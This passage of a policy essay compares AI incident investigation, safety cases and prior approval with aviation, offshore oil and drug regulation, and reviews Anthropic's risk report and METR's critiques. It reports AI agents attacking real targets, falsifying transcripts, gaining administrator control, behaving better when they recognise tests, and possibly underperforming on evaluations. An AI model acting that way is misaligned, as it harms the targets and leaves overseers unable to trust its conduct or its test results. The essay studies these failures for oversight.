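On 8 September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) covered a call by experts for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. The experts argued that the harm so far had been limited but that "luck is no substitute for the law". In November, members of both parties introduced a bill to create a cyber and AI review board, as DiMolfetta reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026). The bill followed a series of technology outages, which suggests that its sponsors are concerned about more than escaped agents.

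The existing arrangements show what such a board would have to improve on.

| Investigation | Power to compel evidence | Access to what failed | Who could cut it short |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, air crashes | Yes | Wreckage, recorders, company records | Congress |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | No | What companies chose to provide | The Department of Homeland Security |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | No | Transcripts and messages, but not the main model | OpenAI |
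| METR at Anthropic | No | Wide access to transcripts and staff | Either side, by declining to extend it after eight weeks |
| AISI's inquiry into its own test | Not needed for its own records | Its own transcripts, and simulated replays | The UK government |

A board that Congress created by law would be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which rested on a presidential order. Its members might still be vulnerable to removal. In May 2025, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

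Of the five conditions for borrowing a reform, a law could do most to satisfy independence, by letting the board choose its cases and enter a company without an invitation. There also seem to be enough survivable failures to investigate for now. But unlike crash investigators, an AI board could not safely wait for disasters, and would have to spend much of its time on near misses.

Findings about broken tasks, unwatched tests and ignored alerts should remain useful after the models involved are replaced, but findings about the models themselves may not. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the flawed reasoning in its incidents and found no definite root cause, although the problem is less common in its newer models.

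The board would also need experts and someone required to respond to its recommendations. The shortage of experts that delays air investigations would probably be worse in AI, where companies pay far more than governments do. The NTSB can address its recommendations to a regulator that has authority over every airline and must reply, but American AI developers have no equivalent regulator. A law could require the developers themselves to answer the board publicly within 90 days, which would be a modest power but more than anyone has today.

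### Falsified logs and repeatable models

The remaining condition is a trustworthy record, and AI is both worse and better than aviation in this respect. The falsified commands that Wijk and colleagues found in July's transcripts were easy to spot, but subtler forgeries would have been harder to find. They studied a copy of the message board from 20 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator-level control of the system that stored it. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages significantly, but could not rule it out.

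An investigator can run an AI model again, a chance that crash investigators very rarely get. When a United Airlines Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, the National Transportation Safety Board spent 21 months on the case and could not determine the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. In 1996 the pilots of a third regained control after a similar roll and landed, so investigators could question them and test the aircraft. This helped the board conclude in 1999 that the rudder could jam and move the opposite way from the pilot's command.

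Anthropic could run this kind of test whenever it wanted. In July it had explained its incidents mainly as operational mistakes, because the models had written that they believed the internet they could see was a simulation. Its researchers later restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the targets were real, it acknowledged the possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and concluded that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue.

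The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often after the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped by itself during the original incident after identifying its target as real. It carried on in most of the reruns, so stopping the first time may have been luck, which the researchers could not have established from the original transcript alone.

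Rerunning a model also lets an investigator estimate how often it attacks, while a single run can show only that an attack is possible. If the model attacks in 40 of 50 reruns, the true rate in those conditions probably lies between about 67% and 89%.

One weakness of rerunning an incident is that the model may realise it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did serious harm about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. AISI likewise found that newer Claude models attacked less and more often remarked that they were being tested. The improvement could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. Replaying an incident that involved 1,200 agents would also be much harder than replaying one that involved a single agent.

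The other weakness is that an investigation depends on somebody keeping the model. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and told METR that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it made the most useful evidence inaccessible. Federal rules forbid an airline to disturb wreckage before the NTSB takes custody of it, except for a few purposes such as rescuing people. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to preserve the model, the test environment and a tamper-proof copy of the agents' logs, and to let investigators run the model under secure conditions. OpenAI encrypted its model instead of deleting it, so an investigator with the legal power to demand access could probably still run it.

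## Safety cases and the offshore oil precedent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company that wants to run the system has to write it before anything goes wrong, whereas an investigation board starts work afterward. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, but they became widely known because of a fire on an oil platform.

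### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha stood in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a safety valve from one of two pumps that handled condensate, a light and very flammable liquid. The valve wasn't ready by evening, so the crew covered the open pipe with a metal plate. At about 9.45 pm the other pump stopped. The night shift apparently knew that the first pump was due for an overhaul and that the work had not begun. But the valve had a separate permit, so they apparently didn't know it was missing, and they started the pump. Condensate escaped around the plate and exploded.

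That leak need not have killed 167 people. The walls near the control room could resist fire but not a blast, because Occidental, the operator, had added gas processing to a platform designed for oil. The crew had set the fire pumps to manual to protect divers, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into pipelines connected to Piper Alpha, and within about 20 minutes one of the gas pipelines burst. Many of the crew had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, which could not land in the smoke, and most of those who stayed there died.

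Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, some of which addressed the particular failures, such as one for better control of work permits. The government had already required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines. But neither measure would have moved the control room away from the gas or given the crew a place to shelter. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster. Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". Inspectors mostly checked equipment against detailed regulations, none of which required anyone to consider whether the crew could survive a large gas fire. Consultants had warned Occidental about such a fire, but its managers thought it too unlikely to plan for.

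Cullen therefore recommended that each operator make the case that its whole installation was safe. Under regulations that took effect in 1993, an operator had to identify everything that could cause a major accident and reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. It also had to show that the crew would have a refuge from fire and smoke, which accidents should disable no more than about once in 1,000 years. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over safety regulation from the government department that also promoted oil production, had to accept the case before the installation could operate. The operator then had a legal duty to follow the procedures it had described.

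This is a process-level reform, since the same duty covers blowouts, collisions with ships and structural collapse as well as leaking pumps.

### Offshore safety since 1990

No accident on a British platform since Piper Alpha in 1988 has been nearly as severe. In March 2012, gas burst from a well on the Elgin platform, and all 238 people on board got off unhurt. The failure was quite different from the one on Piper Alpha, so the escape supports planning for evacuation whatever the cause, though the crew were also lucky that the wind kept the gas away from a burning flare.

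The best comparison between countries comes from *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 people in 2010. The report found that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission recommended that the United States adopt something like the safety case. But rules differed among European countries, and the safety case was only one of many differences between the two regions.

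Britain's own figures are ambiguous. Reported leaks of oil and gas roughly halved between the late 1990s and the late 2010s, but production fell by more than half over the same period. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE inspectors visited nearly 100 installations, all with safety cases that HSE had accepted, and found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The offshore safety record is encouraging, but nobody has separated the effect of written safety cases from the effects of new valves, better-designed platforms and a new regulator.

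### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence about two years earlier.

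Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the loss for the government. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash. Instead, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as form-filling. BAE handed over its analysis with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified. The Ministry's own team and QinetiQ, the company meant to provide independent advice, accepted the analysis.

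The engineering scholar Nancy Leveson (2011) argued that the format itself encourages this. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and she would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the document a "risk case". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry considered that idea and rejected it. They object that AI researchers have since revived it as a companion to the safety case, when its inventors meant it as a replacement. That objection concerns the idea's history more than its merits. Paying a second team to argue that a system is dangerous would directly address what went wrong with the Nimrod.

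AI developers are closer to BAE's position than to that of an engineer designing a new platform. They usually write about a model they have already trained, often one their staff already use, and they have strong commercial reasons to keep using it.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Many engineers add rebuttals, which are reasons an argument might fail. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin included rebuttals in his 1958 account of everyday argument. The table applies these parts to an invented AI model.

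| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the reader should accept | The model cannot break into a well-defended company network without expert help |
| Context | Limits the claim to certain conditions | The released version, with its usual tools, for the next six months |
| Evidence | Reports observations | The model made 60 attempts on practice networks and never succeeded |
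| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | The practice networks are no harder than real ones, and the tests drew out everything the model can do |
| Rebuttal | Gives a reason for doubt, with any reply | The model may have held back, so engineers also trained it on successful attacks and tested it again |

The evidence in this example is weaker than it looks. If all 60 independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. A model that succeeded 1% of the time would pass the test more often than not. If 1,200 such agents, about as many as used the message board in July, each made one attempt, there would be 12 break-ins in total, on average.

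More attempts would help only up to a point. For illustration, Buhl and colleagues define an unacceptable risk as at least one chance in 10 million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. To rule that out by observation alone, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event. A safety case therefore has to rely mainly on argument, and Feakins and colleagues complain that some published AI examples leave the argument out. One places test results directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the results support it.

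The assumption most likely to fail in the example is that the tests drew out everything the model can do. Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues studied this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This supports the rebuttal in the table, though a model trying to keep its abilities hidden might be harder to retrain. The engineers also need successful attacks to use as demonstrations, which they may not have if the model is better at hacking than they are.

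### From a proposal to published reports

In their 2024 proposal, Buhl and colleagues saw two main advantages in safety cases for AI. A written argument exposes its assumptions to criticism, and a developer can change its methods as the technology changes, which a fixed list of tests would not allow. They wanted an independent reviewer to examine each argument before the people in charge decided whether to release a model. They admitted that nobody yet knew how to make an adequate argument for much more dangerous systems.

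Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering tradition, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" and left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that under most AI proposals, developers start the case when the model is finished, by checking whether they can find anything wrong with it. In aviation, engineers start the argument with the design and keep it up to date until the aircraft retires. An aircraft's safety depends on decisions made throughout its development, and testing without a crash is only part of the evidence. A fuller case for an AI model would also justify earlier choices, such as whether to remove weapons information from the training data or adopt a design whose reasoning people can't read.

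The Hugging Face breach strongly supports this criticism. It involved an unreleased model, so a safety case prepared for the model's launch would have come too late. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation before a frontier training run continues, which would move the safety case earlier.

Anthropic has published the most developed examples so far. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models Anthropic offered in summer 2025 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not completely negligible, and the company published the report alongside reviews by its own staff and by METR.

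METR's later reviews were more critical. In March METR (2026) questioned the evidence in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR published two versions of each review because Anthropic was revising its reports in response. The Nimrod's safety case would have benefited in 2004 from an adviser who read it closely enough to send it back.

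### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's conduct almost everywhere, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Its argument consists of eight claims, which in plain language are:

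1. Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm.
3. Severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely.
4. Severe context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic has missed can be expected to do little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe arising from known or context-dependent misalignment.
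6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe arising from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered the ways in which harm could come about well enough.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The sixth claim is weak. Anthropic says only that its safeguards are somewhat likely to work if a model has bad aims everywhere and the company has not noticed. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first claim, that the model could not do much harm unnoticed, and the third, that it does not have such aims.

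Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It concludes from each one alone only that hidden pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

How much the combination is worth depends on whether the four could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that experience with earlier models leaves a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and that each of the other three results is three times as likely to look good if the model is sound. If the three are independent, the chance falls to about 1%. If all of them depend on the model behaving as well in private as it does under observation, they are worth little more than a single result, and the chance is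 about 8%. (These numbers are invented. Anthropic relies mainly on verbal descriptions of likelihood.)

Anthropic lists this kind of weakness among the report's limitations. Its models might hide what they do better, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities or inclinations could also change suddenly as models grow, and some context-dependent misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A rebuttal is useful only if someone addresses it, but reviewers can at least use a list like this to decide where to look.

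### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

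A reviewer who accepts a conclusion but rejects much of the argument for it has found a serious problem, even if nothing needs to stop today. Limited capability is only a temporary reason to consider a model safe, because frontier developers are working to remove the limits. When the next model is more capable, Anthropic will need its other claims to hold, and METR considers those claims weaker. An offshore operator would be in a similar position if it had shown that its platform was safe mainly because the wells were not yet producing much gas.

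Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as fairly lightweight because it rested only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. This version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding the examples, an outside scientist who read the public report carefully could still have overestimated the monitoring.

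Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and after hearing from the company, METR made only minor changes, none of which affected its conclusions. Anthropic behaved well, but the reviewers could not have counted on that when they began.

METR later got much wider access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But although this study was better informed than the earlier one, the redactions made it harder in one respect for outsiders to check.

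The same access informed METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automating AI research since its previous risk report, possibly for good reasons. But a company that writes both the safety argument and the standard can make them agree by changing either, whereas an offshore operator could not change HSE's standard for a platform's refuge.

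### Evidence the model can influence

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, unlike a steel wall, which resists fire equally well whether or not an inspector is watching. This affects several parts of a safety case at once. For example, a developer could report the lower attack rates of newer Claude models in simulated incidents as evidence of better alignment, when part of the drop may occur because the newer models are better at recognising tests.

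Developers can reply with evidence that depends less on the model's good faith, by training a model to have a hidden aim and testing whether investigators can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), and three of four teams succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. The result supports giving outside reviewers that access, though an aim that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

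A developer can also argue, as METR did, that a model lacks the abilities it would need to cause harm, whatever its aims. This is probably the strongest kind of argument available now, but it depends on measuring those abilities, and the model may deliberately underperform when tested.

A model can also review the evidence. Anthropic's risk report, for example, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A language model may well catch errors that tired human reviewers miss in such a long document. But if Claude has a flaw missing from the report, the same flaw could affect its review, so its approval should count for very little as independent evidence about Claude.

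### Greenblatt's objection

In January 2025 Greenblatt argued that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. By high assurance he meant something far stronger than anything companies now publish, perhaps an argument that the total risk of an existential catastrophe from a company's AI over the company's lifetime is below 0.25%. He put the chance of companies making such a case at less than 20% if AI could automate their work within about four years. It is very hard to rule out that a capable model is deliberately deceiving its developers, and he doubted that companies that couldn't rule this out would stop for long, since their competitors would carry on.

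Greenblatt also worried that trying to make a case for safety may change how a team thinks, leading it to collect arguments when it should be collecting evidence about the danger. Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly, which engineers call "paper safety". In their tradition, a safety case records evidence about hazards that engineers have gathered throughout development. The reply describes good practice fairly, but BAE belonged to the same tradition and still produced the Nimrod's flawed safety case.

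Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, draws on her experience as an investigator to reach a view close to Greenblatt's. She argues that companies' claims about the loss of control over AI are too general to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders generate new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge how well the evaluators did. Competitors could then copy effective methods. They now learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, which seldom give enough detail.

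Anthropic's sixth claim shows what she means. "Somewhat likely" could mean 60%, in which case safeguards would fail to prevent 40% of the catastrophes in question, or 85%, in which case they would fail to prevent only 15%.

METR's October verdict is evidence for Greenblatt's forecast. Anthropic, one of the companies that have put the most work into safety cases, still could not confidently rule out misalignment in models that METR considered too limited to be very dangerous. The verdict also shows that a safety case can be useful without providing high assurance. Because Anthropic had separated its claims about capability, alignment and safeguards, METR could say which of them supported the conclusion and which did not. Developers could reasonably keep writing safety cases, as long as nobody treats having one as proof of safety.

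### Offshore conditions and AI conditions

A safety case depends less on past accidents than incident reporting or investigation does, so it can in principle address a catastrophe before the first one happens. This is its main attraction for anyone who fears a failure that nobody survives. But offshore engineers had decades of data about leaks and could test how long a steel beam lasted in a fire. AI developers have a growing record of non-catastrophic escapes and deceptions, but they know much less about how a model's behaviour changes as its abilities grow.

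They also have less reason to trust their measurements, since some models recognise tests and July's agents falsified transcripts. Keeping records out of the agents' reach and running tests on deliberately misaligned models would help, but the evidence would still be less dependable than a fire test.

Offshore platforms last for decades, so an operator can keep improving the same safety case, and British rules now require a thorough review at least every five years. A frontier model may be obsolete within months. Anthropic partly addresses this by covering its current models together in one periodic report. In its June progress report, METR (2026) also preferred regular assessments of a whole company to an assessment of each model at release. A developer can reuse the structure of an argument for the next model but has to collect much of the evidence again.

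External reviewers of AI companies are less independent than offshore inspectors were after 1990. HSE inspectors can board a platform without an invitation, while METR needs the company's agreement and has accepted its right to remove information. Even so, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times this year, whereas QinetiQ never disagreed in public over the Nimrod.

The largest gap is in what happens when the safety argument is inadequate. HSE can refuse to accept an operator's safety case, and the platform may not operate without an accepted one. Nobody was obliged to act on METR's verdict. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about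 risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Unless the law sets the consequences of an inadequate argument, the company that wrote the argument also decides whether to continue.

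## Developer burden of proof and the drug-approval precedent

In the United States, a drug company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. American AI developers are in nearly the opposite position, because they can release a model unless somebody finds grounds to stop them. The two systems differ in who bears the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence on safety is missing or inconclusive.

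This rule is separate from what form the evidence takes. A regulator could put the burden on developers and accept safety cases, trials or a single test score. Conversely, Anthropic has published something close to a safety case without carrying any burden of proof.

Suppose that developers finish 100 new models, 10 of them dangerous, and that tests give a clear and correct answer for 54 of the safe models and 6 of the dangerous ones. The default determines whether the other 40 are released. Releasing them would put four dangerous models in public use, while holding them back would prevent that but also delay 36 safe models. Holding them back is the better default if releasing one dangerous model does more harm than delaying nine safe ones. Better tests would leave fewer models subject to the default, but would not necessarily change that ratio.

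The default also affects how much evidence there is. A company has little reason to pay for a test that might go badly if it can sell without proof, but it will usually pay if it needs the proof to sell.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

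American law did not require safety tests. FDA inspectors could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir," which implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal grounds to act.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a manufacturer to file evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, whatever kind of danger it might pose. A ban on diethylene glycol in medicines, by contrast, would have been a mechanism-level fix. But the company could start selling if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180, so the FDA had to act in time to stop a drug with poor evidence.

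### Thalidomide and the bill that was waiting

The 1938 law later let the FDA delay approval of thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Grünenthal began selling in 1957. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was thin. Each time she told the company that its application was incomplete, it had to resubmit and the 60-day review period started over. In early 1961 she read a report of nerve damage in British patients, which led her to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. She was still waiting for a satisfactory answer when Grünenthal withdrew the drug that November.

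Kelsey did not need to know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and she didn't know, because the company had to supply the missing evidence. Congress had written the rule in response to a poisonous solvent, but it also kept a drug that harmed unborn children off the American market, which makes it a very good example of a reform that generalised. That success also depended on a stubborn reviewer, since a less attentive one could have let the 60 days run out.

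The 1938 law did little to control experiments. Richardson-Merrell had already given more than two million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, many of whom did not know the drug was experimental. The FDA later identified 17 American children whom the drug had harmed, some through tablets from abroad.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 addressed both weaknesses. The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had not objected. The FDA also gained more control over trials, and researchers generally had to get patients' informed consent. The best-known provision required manufacturers to show, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, that a drug worked.

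Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and doctors now use it against a blood cancer and a complication of leprosy, so the failure it exposed was not a lack of efficacy. The efficacy requirement came from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver introduced in April 1961, after long hearings about the high price of drugs, some of which were no better than older ones. By June 1962 his opponents had stripped out much of the bill. In July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and within three months Congress passed a stronger version, though without Kefauver's proposals on patents and prices.

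The efficacy rule is therefore poor evidence that legislators learn general lessons from disasters. Kefauver had written it to solve another problem, and it got the votes to pass because of thalidomide. People who want a general reform to pass after the next serious AI incident should probably draft it beforehand.

The rule led the FDA to find failures that thalidomide had not exposed. After 1962, the agency reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984, it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) ineffective.

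### What the 1962 law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to predict that the number would have stayed at about 41 without the amendments, so he attributed the whole fall to them. He found little sign that they had mainly kept out ineffective drugs, and he put the net loss to consumers at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

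Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that companies and doctors would have become more careful after thalidomide whatever Congress did. A simple count also treats a copy of an existing drug as equal to a breakthrough. A comparison with Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy in the 1960s, helps separate these explanations. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the decade and about threefold in Britain. New drugs were becoming harder to find in both countries, but the American law probably made the fall considerably worse.

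Peltzman argued in part that the market already punished companies for selling useless drugs, because doctors stopped prescribing them. That argument is weaker for dangerous AI because the victim is often not the customer, as when OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face.

### From disclosure to prior approval

Current AI rules and proposals differ in what developers must show and what happens if they don't. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, with drug law at the end for comparison.

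| Rule or proposal | Who must show what | To whom | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors must show that they are competent and independent; developers need show nothing | A state agency | The auditor loses or never gets official recognition |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | The public | A penalty of up to $1 million |
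| White House Accord | Six companies have promised to let outsiders audit their internal controls | Auditors the companies hire | No penalty, since the promise is voluntary |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers must show that they comply with the law | An outside auditor, every year | The auditor records it in a report that state officials can read |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk must show that they have assessed and reduced it | The European Commission | Fines, or limits on selling the model |
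| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Large developers must publish risk reports and have an outsider evaluate them | The public and a federal agency | Fines, or a ban on further releases |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers of very large models must take part in federal testing | The Department of Energy | No release, and at least $1 million a day for violations |
| Altman and Brockman's limits (proposal) | Developers must show adequate safeguards before passing a limit on capability | Depends on the agreement | The developer stays below the limit |
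| US drug law | A company must show that a drug is safe and works | The FDA | No sale |

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they claim. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required an annual independent audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but legislators dropped that requirement.

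In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with recognised expertise in AI risk. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported.

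SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, and its final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states this explicitly. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" and the first of its kind in the country, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

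McNerney's original bill would have moved the burden of proof in developers' favour. The March 2025 version offered them immunity from civil lawsuits over models certified by a private body, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By May, certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). Under the final law, a developer's having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Dropping the immunity protected people's right to sue but removed the main reason for a developer to volunteer.

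California does require audits of companion chatbots. Under SB 1119, operators must assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The state therefore requires more outside checking of companion chatbots than of frontier models that can break into a company's servers.

Illinois goes further on frontier models. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Auditors must say whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any serious departures and assess its internal controls. But developers comply mostly by following a framework they wrote themselves, so a company could pass its audit and still have a dangerous model. A federal discussion draft,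 the Great American AI Act, would require licensed auditors to check twice a year whether the framework is adequate.

Industry groups told California legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures and too few resources for complex work. They had an interest in that conclusion, but METR's difficulties at OpenAI suggest that they were largely right. Few people will train as AI auditors unless the law requires audits, but that requirement is hard to impose without trained auditors. California has started by addressing the supply of auditors, while Illinois has started with the legal requirement.

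### The White House Accord and powers to stop a release

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. WilmerHale describes the federal approach as favouring industry self-regulation over government oversight. A company that misled the public about its audit might face a deception complaint, but a bad audit would not keep a model off the market.

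The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reported that the European Commission gained these powers in August. Developers still don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission has to find a problem and decide to act, so a model will generally stay on the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model but would not have to pass the tests, although people often describe the programme as an approval system. The department would also have to draw up options for permanent oversight, possibly including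 licences. Congress has not passed the bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar pattern in the states up to June 2026, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

OpenAI and Anthropic made different proposals that June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's deployment, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a deployment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and modeled his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration.

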